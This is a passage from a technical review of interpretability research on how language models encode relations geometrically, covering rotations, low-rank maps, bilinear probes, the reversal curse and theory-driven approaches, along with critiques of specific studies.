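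The two accounts are hard to tell apart because both imply that the network's activity will correlate with the traces of the representation matrices. In a 2026 online forum post, a researcher described experiments on two groups of 104 elements that have identical tables of traces but different subgroups. One group has 53 two-element subgroups, and the other has only one. A probe could often read the answer's coset from a trained transformer's hidden states with perfect accuracy, but on average it did no better than a baseline with access only to the representations the network relied on. The probe's success is therefore not evidence for the coset account here, though this doesn't prove that the network multiplies matrices.

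Another measure was how much of the output the full matrices explain beyond their traces. With 27 matched pairs of training runs, the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.25), which the researcher described as a real null result. With 105 pairs, they differed significantly (p = 0.0019), but in the opposite direction to the researcher's prediction.

The researcher also repeated the experiment on addition modulo 113. The representation formula explained only about 55% of the variance in the scores, compared with 95% for Nanda and colleagues, even though 98% of the variance depended only on the sum a + b. Much of the variance that the formula missed came from multiples of the frequencies that the network already used. So the formula can be an incomplete description of a network even when the network clearly adds on circles.

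### Does a language model turn its circles?

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock method in three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using ordinary sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a number's hidden state is close to a generalised helix, which consists of a straight line and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of period 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 are at the same point, so the angle gives the last digit. The operator for adding b rotates each circle and shifts the number b units along the line.

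Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a sum, replacing the hidden state for the first number with a reconstruction of the state for a different number, and measuring how much the score of the new answer rose.

| Replacement for the hidden state | Rise in the score |
|---|---|
| The entire state | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Principal components | 6.13 |
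| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix did better than the same number of principal components (the directions of greatest variance), so the periodic structure isn't just a convenient summary of the data. It did worse than principal components on three of the five other tasks, including integer division, so the model probably also represents numbers in other ways.

In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token, and the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock method, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They therefore have strong evidence for the helices that represent the inputs and the sum, but weaker evidence that the models compute the sum by rotation.

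*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B calculates with months by adding numbers, not by the more obvious method of rotating the circle of months that Engels and colleagues found. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The model combines the month and the duration in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. If it did this by rotating a circle of months, the circle should be present at that layer and token. Probes found a circle at the input month's token, but they could not reliably find one for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

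Feucht and colleagues also swapped small subspaces of the hidden state between prompts. Moving the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". In the other direction, moving the result of the August question into an unrelated sum made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Swaps like this gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never a month. The month circle can't explain these results, because it puts 14 and 2 at the same point, but the model distinguishes them.

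Rotation may still occur on the circles that represent numbers. "Four months after November" becomes 11 + 4. On the circle of period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 11 is at 36 degrees and adding 4 turns it to 180 degrees, the position of numbers that end in 5. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in the layer, that write to circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 multiply a signal that depends on the starting point by one that depends on the duration, as the trigonometric identities require.

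However, Feucht and colleagues could steer the model's answers through these circles only by making the circular components ten times their normal size, which suggests that other features also contribute. They studied one model, using only questions about later dates, and did not find out how the model gets from 15 to March.

Their findings are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who intervened mainly in earlier layers, at the month token. A model could read November's position on the month circle, convert it to 11, and do the addition elsewhere. The circle would then affect the answer without the model doing the addition as a rotation.

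### Attention heads that line up two curves

Line breaking is a clearer example of a model applying such an operator. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict when the next word will no longer fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, does this. They averaged its hidden states for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variance. Moving a hidden state to another count's position on this curve changed whether the model predicted a line break.

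The model represents the width of the previous lines on a second curve. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and a width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, with a cosine of only about 0.25. Certain attention heads multiply the count vectors by their query matrix and the width vectors by their key matrix. The highest cosines are then almost 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. Each of these heads therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Several heads use different offsets, and their combined output indicates how many characters remain.

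Gurnee and colleagues point out that this would not work in one dimension. If counts and widths were positions on a line, the attention score would be proportional to their product, which keeps growing as either number grows. On a circle, the dot product of two points is the cosine of the angle between them, so it peaks when the points coincide. Rotating one set of points first can move the peak to any chosen offset.

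This is direct evidence about an operator, because the matrices that align the curves are the model's own weights, not a map that researchers fitted to its hidden states. But Gurnee and colleagues call the operation a rotation because it aligns the curves, and they do not report whether it preserves lengths. The cosine of almost 1 also needs some caution, because it depends on the arbitrary scaling of queries and keys that Yao and colleagues describe. The offset should be judged from the dot products, which this scaling does not affect.

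### Rotations in a few dimensions

In each of these cases, the points occupy far fewer dimensions than the n − 1 that n points can span around their average.

| Concepts | Number of points | Most dimensions they could span | Dimensions that do most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays in Mistral and Llama | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Numbers in GPT-J | 100 | 99 | 9 |
| Numbers modulo 113 | 113 | 112 | 10 |
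| Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku | 150 | 149 | 6 |

The last column lists a different measurement in each row. For weekdays, it is the size of the circle that Engels and colleagues used in their interventions. For GPT-J, it is the number of functions in the helix, which recovered 86% of the effect of replacing the entire state. The other two rows list the approximate rank of the output matrix and the number of dimensions that hold 95% of the variance.

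When a relation's only answers are five continents, the small number of answers is enough to explain the low rank. This might also explain the low rank for weekdays, but it can't explain the other cases here. The network that adds modulo 113 uses ten dimensions to distinguish 113 answers.

The rotation hypothesis and the low-rank hypothesis can therefore both be true of the same relation. An operator for "plus 4" modulo 113 can rotate each of the five circles by its own angle and discard everything outside the ten dimensions they span. The operator then has rank ten and acts as a rotation within that subspace.

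These relations suit rotations because they are one-to-one, they come in equal steps, and most of them either form a closed cycle or contain one, as numbers do in their last digit. The relation between a country and its capital has no repeated step or cycle, so the symmetry of the data gives no comparable reason to expect a rotation there.

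## Argument order, inverse relations and chains of relations

The relation between a country and its capital has an inverse and can be one step in a chain, as in "the mayor of the capital of France". Rotations, low-rank maps and bilinear scores behave differently when we reverse or chain them. Researchers can therefore test these encodings against a model's hidden states and answers, without relying on the singular values of a fitted matrix.

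### What each form predicts

| Form | Reversed relation | Two relations in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Shift, s + b | o − b | A shift by b₁ + b₂, in either order |
| Rotation, Rs | Rᵀo | R₂R₁, which is another rotation |
| Low-rank map, Ws | No inverse | W₂W₁, whose rank cannot exceed the lower of the two ranks |
| Bilinear score, sᵀMo | oᵀMᵀs | Not fixed by the two scores alone |

The bilinear prediction holds for M of any rank, because sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) assumes the shift's prediction for simplicity in its theory of a one-layer transformer, where the vector for a reversed relation is the negative of the forward relation's vector.

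A low-rank map loses less information than the table suggests. A map of rank ten may keep enough of France's vector to distinguish it from every other country's, so a second low-rank map could take Paris to a point nearer to France than to any other country. The logarithmic widths in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* suggest that this could also work for very large sets.

A chain of low-rank maps keeps the same rank, however long it is, if each map writes to the dimensions that the next one reads. If those dimensions don't match, the chain can lose rank. For example, if W₁ keeps only the first of two coordinates and W₂ keeps only the second, then W₂W₁ sends every vector to zero.

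### Chains without written steps

Language models often fail to chain facts when they can't write out the intermediate steps. The forum post *Which Relations Can Be Generalized Implicitly?* cites a study in which models learned that Russ is the spouse of Hay and that Hay was born in Detroit, but could not infer where Russ's spouse was born. This failure doesn't favour either hypothesis, since both rotations and low-rank maps can be chained. The model may be unable to apply the second operator to the first one's output. An LRE, for example, maps a middle-layer state to a last-layer state, which leaves no layers to apply a second operator.

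The post also describes a type of chain that a small model can learn. The example is an invented matching game with six categories, such as animals, colours and gemstones, and eight sets that each contain one item from every category. If dog, red and quartz are in the same set, then dog matches red and red matches quartz. The author trained Pythia-70M on some pairs of categories and tested it on others. With six training pairs, the model learned nothing about the rest. With 12 it got some of them right, and with 24 it generalised properly. A linear probe could read an item's set from a late layer, which fits the author's explanation that the model maps the item to its set and then the set to the answer.

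Low-rank maps could reverse and chain these relations without loss. Let Aᵢ take an item in category i to a code for its set, and let Bⱼ take the code to the matching item in category j. The operator from i to j is BⱼAᵢ. Continuing to category k gives BₖAⱼBⱼAᵢ, which equals BₖAᵢ because AⱼBⱼ returns the same code. Eight codes need at most eight dimensions, so every operator has low rank, yet the operators can be chained indefinitely, and BᵢAⱼ returns each item in category j to the original item in category i. A model's success at reversing and chaining relations therefore doesn't rule out low-rank maps.

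Family relations have no such shortcut, because each step from John to his father to his father's sister needs a new fact. The author did not intervene on the set code to check that the model uses it. The author acknowledges a serious flaw in another part of the post, about which group operations networks can learn.

### The reversal curse

A model that has learned "A is B's parent" often fails to infer "B is A's child". Researchers call this the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that reversing a statement sometimes requires changing the relation as well as swapping the names. Swapping only the names here would give "B is A's parent", which is false.

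Kim and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on 1,000 invented families to study the curse. Each family had ten members and 36 facts about husbands, wives, parents, children and siblings. The models saw all the facts for half of the families. For the other half, the researchers withheld the 12 facts about mothers and fathers, which a model could infer from the facts about sons, daughters and spouses.

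They trained 27 models of 206 million parameters each, using nine strengths of weight decay, a method that pulls weights towards zero during training. Every model learned its training facts perfectly. The models trained with weight decay below 1.0 all did badly on the withheld facts. With stronger weight decay, some models answered almost all of these correctly, while others still failed. Weight decay therefore seems to help a model find a general solution but doesn't guarantee it.

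The researchers then compared three probes on a model that had overcome the curse and one that hadn't. Each probe had to find the object of a relation in families not used to fit it. A probe that recognised only the family and the relation would be right a third of the time, because each family has three possible answers. In the successful model, the bilinear probe's accuracy peaked above 95% in the middle layers, while LREs and shifts stayed near or below a third. In the other model, all three did poorly on average, although LREs worked for a few relations in some of the models that hadn't overcome the curse.

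A bilinear score is itself a linear map followed by a comparison with each candidate, so the result is weaker evidence against linear maps than it seems. Unlike the bilinear probe, the LREs were not fitted to correct answers, and they had to predict a state in a different layer. Using up to 500 examples per relation didn't improve the LREs, so they didn't fail because the sample was small. A linear map trained to predict the object's state at the same layer would have been a closer comparison.

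Shifts worked only for husbands and wives. In these data, "husband" always leads from a woman to a man and "wife" from a man to a woman, so the two can be opposite shifts. Kim and colleagues call this relation symmetric, but a shift couldn't encode it if it were.

### Do the fitted matrices invert and compose?

Kim and colleagues also found that, in the successful model, the transpose of the "husband" matrix accurately identified wives, and the transpose of the "sister" matrix identified brothers. They treat this as evidence that the model's representation has an algebraic structure.

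However, their fitting method guarantees this result once the probe works. It fits M to a table X that has a 1 for every true pair and a 0 for every other pair. The formula for the solution treats subjects and objects alike, so transposing X also transposes M. The table of wives is the transpose of the table of husbands. The tables of brothers and sisters are also transposes of each other, because every sibling pair in the example families is a brother and a sister. Transposing M therefore gives the matrix that the method would have fitted to the inverse relation with the same penalty.

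Kim and colleagues also multiplied the matrices for "mother" and "husband" to find a child's father, and this too was accurate in the middle layers. This composition test is more informative because it works only if both matrices identify the mother by similar directions, which the accuracy of the separate probes doesn't guarantee. Suppose the mother's state is m = (1, 1), the "mother" matrix turns the child's state into u = (1, 0), and the "husband" matrix turns the father's state into v = (0, 1). Both vectors should have a high dot product with m, and both dot products are 1, but the product of the matrices gives the score u · v = 0.

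Kim and colleagues report neither the singular values of these matrices nor any test of orthogonality. The fitted matrices could not have shown whether the model encodes the relations as orthogonal or low-rank maps. The table for each relation has rank 375, because there are 125 families with three possible answers each. Without the ridge penalty, M could therefore have a rank of at most 375 out of 896, however the model encodes the relation.

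The table also rules out a perfect fit by an orthogonal M if the hidden states span the whole space. No man in these data has a husband, so a man's score with every candidate should be 0. But an orthogonal matrix turns his state into a non-zero vector, which can't be perpendicular to every state. A better test of the rotation hypothesis, requiring no fitting, would compare the distances between wives' states with the distances between their husbands' states. For the low-rank hypothesis, researchers could limit the rank of M and see at what rank accuracy starts to fall.

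### Edits that spread to related facts

If a model encodes a fact and its reverse together, changing one should change the other. Kim and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning part of one layer to change who a woman's husband was, then asking for the new husband's wife and children and for the children's father. Both models learned the new marriage almost perfectly, but only the one that had overcome the reversal curse updated the related facts. Across models, the accuracy of the bilinear probe predicted how well edits spread to related facts (R² = 0.939).

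This correlation doesn't show that the bilinear structure causes edits to spread. A model could do well on both measures because it has learned how family relations fit together. Edits also worked best in layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the probe was most accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to happen while the model is still forming the representation. They did not alter the bilinear structure, and they leave open whether large pretrained models have it.

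*Dynamics Reveals Structure* (Chang, Mucsányi and Oh, ICML 2026) analyzes theoretically what a model needs for every small update to spread correctly. Each fact q has a score, such as the log-probability of its answer. The gradient φ(q) measures how sensitive the score is to each weight, so a small weight update Δ changes the score by about φ(q) · Δ.

Suppose that any update that makes "Beth is Ann's mother" more likely must make its negation less likely by the same amount, and "Ann is Beth's child" more likely by the same amount. For this to hold for every possible update, the gradients must satisfy

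φ(not q) = −φ(q) and φ(reverse of q) = φ(q)

Chang and colleagues also require that logically unrelated facts have linearly independent gradients, so that an update can change one fact without changing the others. They prove that each gradient must then be a sum of products of two factors, one that depends only on the two entities and one that depends only on the relation. Negation flips the sign of the relation factor. Under the condition on reversed facts, there are two types of product. In the first, the order of the entities makes no difference. In the second, swapping the entities flips the sign of the entity factor and reversing the relation flips the sign of the relation factor, so the two changes cancel.

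A bilinear score can meet the condition on reversed facts by using a matrix M for one direction and Mᵀ for the other, because every change to M then changes both scores equally. M is also the sum of (M + Mᵀ)/2, whose contribution to the score doesn't depend on the order of the arguments, and (M − Mᵀ)/2, whose contribution changes sign when the arguments are swapped. Both properties hold for M of any rank, whether or not it is orthogonal.

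### The obstacle for composition

Chains of relations are harder. If Beth is Ann's only possible mother, "Carl is the husband of Ann's mother" is equivalent to "Beth is Ann's mother, and Carl is Beth's husband". So Chang and colleagues study statements of the form "p and q". They assume that a rule F computes the gradient of "p and q" from the gradients of p and q alone. They also assume that F preserves linear relationships, meaning that if a weighted sum of gradients is zero, it stays zero after we add "and q" to every statement in it. F is therefore bilinear.

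The contradiction then takes three lines. Let φ be the gradient of p, so that −φ is the gradient of "not p".

- "p and p" means the same as p, so F(φ, φ) = φ.
- "Not p and not p" means the same as "not p", so F(−φ, −φ) = −φ.
- F is bilinear, so the two minus signs cancel and F(−φ, −φ) = F(φ, φ) = φ.

Hence φ = −φ, so φ is zero and no small update can change the score of any fact. Chang and colleagues show that the conflict remains even if negation is only approximately a change of sign, unless F becomes increasingly unstable.

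The assumption about linear relationships is the weak point, because even perfectly coherent beliefs violate it. P(p) and P(not p) sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, as the condition on negation requires. But P(p and q) and P(not p and q) sum to P(q), whose gradient is generally not zero. If p and q are independent, P(p and q) is P(p)P(q), so an update's effect on it depends on the current probabilities as well as the gradients.

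The same is true of relation operators. If a model computes R₂R₁s, then changing R₁ to R₁ + Δ changes the result by R₂Δs. The update carries through the chain automatically, but its effect depends on the current R₂. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model can't chain rotations or low-rank maps, or that small updates can never spread along a chain. Chang and colleagues describe their conditions as deliberately strict, and say that a model that doesn't meet them only lacks a guarantee.

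They also measured gradients in three language models, using 410 pairs of prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not", both scored on the answer "Paris". Under the theory, the cosine between the two gradients should be −1. The averages were 0.85 in Qwen3-4B, 0.86 in Qwen3-30B and 0.62 in OLMo-3-7B. So an update that makes the true statement more likely tends to make the false one more likely too.

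Part of this similarity probably comes from the shared answer. The gradients cover only the last transformer block and the unembedding, and both are computed to raise the score of the same word. Comparing with an unrelated prompt whose answer is also "Paris" would show how much of the similarity is related to negation.

### Order encoded by magnitude

A model can also record which item comes first without applying a different operator to each. *Order by Scale* (2025) reports this in a small transformer with attention layers but no MLPs. The model represents an ordered pair as a weighted sum of two vectors, and the relative size of the weights gives the order. For example, 0.7a + 0.3b could stand for "a, then b", and 0.3a + 0.7b for "b, then a". The original hypothesis was that the model would use different directions for different positions, for instance by multiplying each item by a matrix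 for its position and adding the results.

No single linear map can reverse the order of every pair in this scheme. A map T that turns 0.7a + 0.3b into 0.3a + 0.7b, and vice versa, must send a to b. To do the same for the pair a and c, it must also send a to c. So neither a rotation nor a low-rank map can be a general "swap" operator, although the code itself is a weighted average, which an attention head naturally produces.

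A follow-up study of the same toy model, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, adds causal evidence. It trained sparse autoencoders on the model and found one feature whose strength correlated at 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second. Rescaling this feature swapped the order in 49.8% of all outputs and in 77.8% of those where the feature was active. *Order by Scale* leaves the search for this mechanism in full language models to future work.

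Small attention-only models can encode relations by adding vectors rather than by magnitude. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* trained a two-layer model to answer questions about texts such as "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London." For each fact, the first layer writes an address that is close to the sum of a vector for the person and a vector for the relation. It stores the answer separately, and the second layer finds it by matching the address. The sum explains 99.8% of the variance in the addresses, and changing an address makes the model give the answer from a different fact. Adding the relation's vector resembles a shift from Alice to an address rather than from Alice to Paris.

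### Relations with three to six arguments

Rotations and low-rank maps take one subject to one object, so it isn't obvious how they would apply to "Ann gave Bob the book", which has three arguments. Kobrosly looked for a geometric signature of such relations in Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

The method reduces each hidden state in a prompt to k coordinates, takes the vectors of k tokens in a fixed order, and computes the sign of their determinant. For three tokens, the sign distinguishes left-handed from right-handed arrangements of the vectors. Kobrosly calls k the rank, but it is unrelated to the rank of a relation operator. The method then measures how mixed the signs are across the relations in a prompt, from 0 bits if they all agree to 1 bit if half are positive. As a control, it scrambles the arguments, taking each from a different relation in the same prompt.

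The table shows how many bits higher the scrambled arguments scored when k equalled the number of arguments.

| Model | 3 arguments | 4 arguments | 5 arguments | 6 arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.640 | 0.594 | 0.826 | 0.953 |
| Llama 70B | 0.306 | 0.473 | 0.644 | 0.397 |
| Llama 405B | 0.114 | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.375 |

All the differences remained positive when Kobrosly chose the layer using half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. The difference was also larger at this k than at any smaller k, which Kobrosly interprets as a sign that the model represents the relation as a whole.

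The scrambled control does not rule out the simpler explanation that word order alone produces the difference. Suppose a token's coordinates are (1, t), where t is its position in the text. The determinant for two tokens is then t₂ − t₁, which is positive whenever the second token comes later. The arguments of a real relation always appear in the same order within a prompt, so their determinants have the same sign. A scrambled second argument may come from an earlier sentence than the first, which flips the sign. A fairer control would scramble the arguments while keeping their order in the text.

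The peak at the full number of arguments may result from how the method selects tokens. With three arguments and k = 3, every group contains the first, second and third arguments. With k = 2, the groups mix three types of pair: first and second, first and third, and second and third. If two types are always positive and the third is always negative, the score is 0.92 bits, even though each type is perfectly consistent. When Kobrosly added the relation word to each group, the peak usually moved up by one, which this explanation would also predict.

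Kobrosly then tried to change the models' answers. Each prompt described an eight-by-eight grid with YES or NO in each cell, and the model had to choose the right description of the pattern. Kobrosly gave the layer 5 hidden states at the YES and NO tokens the arrangement they had in a prompt with a different pattern, keeping their average fixed. A recovery of 1 means the preference for the other pattern's answer became as strong as in that pattern's own prompt.

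| Change to the hidden states | Recovery in 70B | Recovery in 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement from the other pattern | 1.006 | 0.995 |
| Random rotation of the arrangement | 0.478 | 0.603 |
| Noise of the same size | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Average only | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The controls rule out general damage to the hidden states, but the intervention may still just be rewriting the grid. In an early layer, the state at a YES token probably encodes little more than "YES", so importing the arrangement from another pattern changes which cells the model reads as YES. If both grids have the same number of YES cells, their averages hardly differ, and shifting the average should have no effect. The experiment also used only 32 prompts, all with the same target pattern, and the 8B model could not do the task.

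## Testing mathematical theories of representation against trained models

Most research on circles and relation operators starts with researchers noticing a pattern in a trained network's vectors, then working out what the pattern does. In theory-driven interpretability, theorists first derive from mathematics what a network's representations should look like, then check trained models. The Lie-group version of the rotation hypothesis is theory-driven. It is attractive because rotations have inverses, can be composed without loss and can be of any size, not because researchers kept finding rotations between countries and capitals.

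*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares mechanistic interpretability to biology and proposes a "learning mechanics" that would play the role of physics. This theory would derive the properties of trained networks from the training process. Its predictions should be quantitative and easy to check by experiment, and theorists should state explicitly where it stops applying.

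In Karkada and colleagues' theory of month circles, if the association between months fades exponentially with the time between them, a single number σ sets the strength of every wave in the months' vectors. The wave that repeats n times a year has an amplitude roughly proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²). With σ = 1, the twice-a-year wave should be 52% as strong as the once-a-year wave, and the three-times-a-year wave 35% as strong. The theory also predicts that when a linear probe reads a date from the top r principal components, its squared error should shrink in proportion to 1/r. Word vectors trained on Wikipedia followed this prediction.

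The rotation hypothesis is far less specific, because it leaves the planes and angles of each relation's rotation open.

Computational mechanics, another theory-driven approach, starts from what an ideal predictor would need to remember. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins, which land heads 80% and 20% of the time, and keeps tossing it. After two heads, the probability that it is the first coin is 94%. After a head and a tail, it is 50% in either order, so an ideal predictor can treat both orders as the same state. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) cites direct evidence that transformers trained on such controlled processes encode these probabilities geometrically in the residual stream. But *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that the approach does not predict whether a network will generalise to sequences it hasn't seen, so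 the study has to add a hypothesis about the architecture to predict this.

### Features read through a linear interface

Linear probes work surprisingly well on transformers, which are highly nonlinear. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the architecture makes this inevitable. Its theorem assumes four things about the model: layers add their outputs to the residual stream, attention heads and the unembedding read from it linearly, all positions and contexts share the same weights, and the final scores are linear in the last hidden state.

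The theorem covers any feature that occurs in several contexts and that a linear interface can decode. For example, "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" both express the feature France. A feature is decodable if some direction w gives the same dot product w · h for every hidden state h that expresses the same value of the feature. If h₁ and h₂ express the same value, then w · h₁ = w · h₂, so w · (h₁ − h₂) = 0. The two states can therefore differ only in directions perpendicular to w, and the information about the feature lies in a subspace that doesn't depend on the context.

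Assuming that one fixed direction decodes the feature in every context is nearly the same as assuming a shared subspace, so the premise already contains most of the conclusion. The premise is also stricter than the task requires. To answer "Paris", a model's final state only has to lie in the region where "Paris" scores highest, and w · h can vary a good deal within that region.

Saurez and colleagues then argue that a token's own hidden state points along the direction of its feature, so the state for "France" would be a multiple of the France direction, but this doesn't follow because the state can also contain parts unrelated to the feature. For example, if w is (1, 0) and the state for "France" is (2, 5), the part along w is (2, 0), and the 5 is unrelated to the feature. Their experiments support a weaker claim. In LLaMA3-8B, between 86% and 98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset,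 gave a class name such as "France" a higher average cosine with descriptions of its own class than with descriptions of other classes.

They also trained a small transformer to divide modulo 97, with an MLP in place of its linear output layer. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. The probe succeeded in some training runs, where the numbers formed circles. So a network can do the task without linearly readable answers if its output layer doesn't require them. With an ordinary output layer the probe could hardly fail, since that layer is itself a linear probe.

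The theorem constrains the place where a later component reads the answer, but it doesn't determine which operator takes France to Paris. Suppose the direction w detects Paris in the object's state o, and o = Ts for some matrix T, where s is the subject's state. Then w · o = (Tᵀw) · s, so the direction Tᵀw detects the same fact in s. This is true whether T is a rotation or has rank ten. The model could even use a lookup table to get from s to o, provided the result is linearly readable at the end.

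### Which operators can training build?

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) derive operators from symmetries in the training data. Suppose a vocabulary consists of pairs, such as France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo, and the data stay statistically the same if we exchange one pair for another or swap the two members of a pair. Training then treats all pairs alike, and the weight from one token to another can take only three values: p for the token itself, q for its partner and r for any unrelated token.

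| | France | Paris | Japan | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | p | q | r | r |
| Paris | q | p | r | r |
| Japan | r | r | p | q |
| Tokyo | r | r | q | p |

Subtracting r from every entry of an output matrix shifts all the tokens' scores by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. The result is aI + bC, where I is the identity on the tokens' dimensions, a = p − r and b = q − r. The matrix C swaps each token's vector with its partner's and sends everything outside the tokens' dimensions to zero.

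Within each pair, aI + bC stretches the sum of the two vectors by |a + b| and their difference by |a − b|. With a = 1 and b = 3, the non-zero singular values are therefore 4 and 2, and the map isn't a rotation, even up to a constant factor. If a = 0, the non-zero singular values are all equal. The operator then preserves lengths within the tokens' dimensions and discards the rest, which combines the two hypotheses about relations.

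In the experiments, training ended near this special case. Musat and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer to complete pairs of tokens. Their theory reduces the model's attention and output matrices to 28 coordinates, of which four had most of the effect. Three formed a circuit that copies the partner from earlier in the context, and the fourth was the swap C, which recalls a memorised partner. When they confined training to these four coordinates, the network learned much as it had without the restriction.

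The theory also predicts that once the network has memorised the usual partners, the gradient for copying falls to a fraction f + (1 − f)v of its former size. Here f is the share of rare tokens, which have no fixed partner, and v is how often a common token appears with an unusual partner. If f is 10% and v is 20%, the gradient falls to 28% of its former size.

Real countries and capitals don't have these symmetries. France appears in text far more often than Tuvalu, and country names appear in different sentences from capital names. Musat and colleagues can extend the theory to relations that run in one direction, but they also assume that all token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. This requires at least as many dimensions as tokens, so the theory can't show whether a model would compress a relation into fewer dimensions. They prove that a network whose weights already have the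 predicted form will keep it during training, but they have only experimental evidence that other networks move towards this form.

### Describing a transformer without coordinates

*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) concerns a symmetry in how the model is described, not in its data. Rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves the model's computation the same, so François and Ravera propose rewriting transformers in terms of quantities that the rotation doesn't change, such as the dot products between the token vectors in a prompt. For the weights, they use each head's combined query-key and value-output matrices.

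This does not support the rotation hypothesis, because rotating the whole stream only changes the description. We can redescribe any relation operator this way, whether it is a rotation, a rank-ten map or a zero matrix. In addition, "relational" here refers to dot products between tokens, not to facts such as which city is the capital of France.

The approach is still useful for choosing what to measure. If different models agree up to a rotation, as Murphy and Brostow found they approximately do, a theory about dot products can hold for all of them, while a theory about coordinates would have to be reworked for each one.

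François and Ravera present a framework but report no benchmarks. They acknowledge that rotary position encoding and LayerNorm, an older normalisation method, reduce the symmetry of practical models. They leave open whether training in the reduced quantities would be faster or more accurate.

### Geometry that random concepts share

A theory can make a correct prediction that would have held whether or not the theory was true. In a paper presented orally at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Park and colleagues made two predictions about the geometry of concepts in a hierarchy. The vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and the categories of a concept should form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle generalised to any number of dimensions. They measured angles after whitening the unembedding rows, which rescales the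 space so that the rows vary equally in all directions. Both predictions held in the open model Gemma-2B.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with categories made of random, unrelated objects and found the same geometry. They also found it for opposites such as joy and sadness, which were roughly perpendicular, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions.

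Their explanation is that whitening a space with thousands of dimensions makes almost all vectors nearly perpendicular. Even without whitening, two random directions in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. A small example shows why made-up hierarchies then pass the test. If "violin", "Tuesday" and "gravel" have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and we call the three a category, its average is m = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). When x is the vector for "violin", m · (x − m) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, as the theory requires of a real hierarchy. The same holds when x is the average of any two members.

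Park and colleagues reply that the predicted right angle isn't automatic, because it disappears if we replace the vector for "animal" with a random one. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes this reply and makes essentially the following objection. The control is too weak, because if the vector for "mammal" and the random vector are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between their difference and the random vector is −0.71 simply because we subtracted the random vector from an unrelated one. The made-up category is a stronger control because its vector comes from its own members, as the vector for "animal" does.

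A better defence would use members that played no part in computing the category's vector. If we average only "violin" and "Tuesday", the result is (1/2, 1/2, 0), which has a dot product of 0 with "gravel". The vectors m and x − m are no longer at right angles, since m · (x − m) is now −1/2. With a real category such as "animal", an animal left out of the average should still have a substantial component along the category's vector. If held-out members passed this test, that would show that the model represents the category, but the right angles would remain weak evidence for the theory that predicted them.

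The same danger applies to relation operators. For instance, unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine near zero, so a near-zero cosine between two relations' shifts is weak evidence for any theory that predicted it.

### A prediction that came out backwards

In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) predicted that holonomy would be stronger in planes whose directions carry meaning for the model, and tested this under stricter rules. Holonomy is the change in direction that an arrow can undergo when we carry it around a closed loop on a curved surface, even if we never turn it along the way. For example, if we carry an arrow from a globe's North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back to the pole, it will have turned by 90 degrees.

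The study used Gemma 2 2B and feature directions from a sparse autoencoder. At each of 390 hidden states, Richards compared a plane spanned by two active features with a plane spanned by one active and one inactive feature. For each plane, Richards measured the rotation per unit of area around a small loop, with lengths and angles defined by how layer 13 responds to changes in the output of layer 12. Richards fixed the hypotheses, analysis and decision rules before seeing the measurements, and chose a sample large enough to detect a 25% difference with 90% probability.

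The active planes had about 26% less holonomy, with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 36%. It is therefore fairly clear that they had less, but the interval includes reductions too small to meet Richards's standard of importance.

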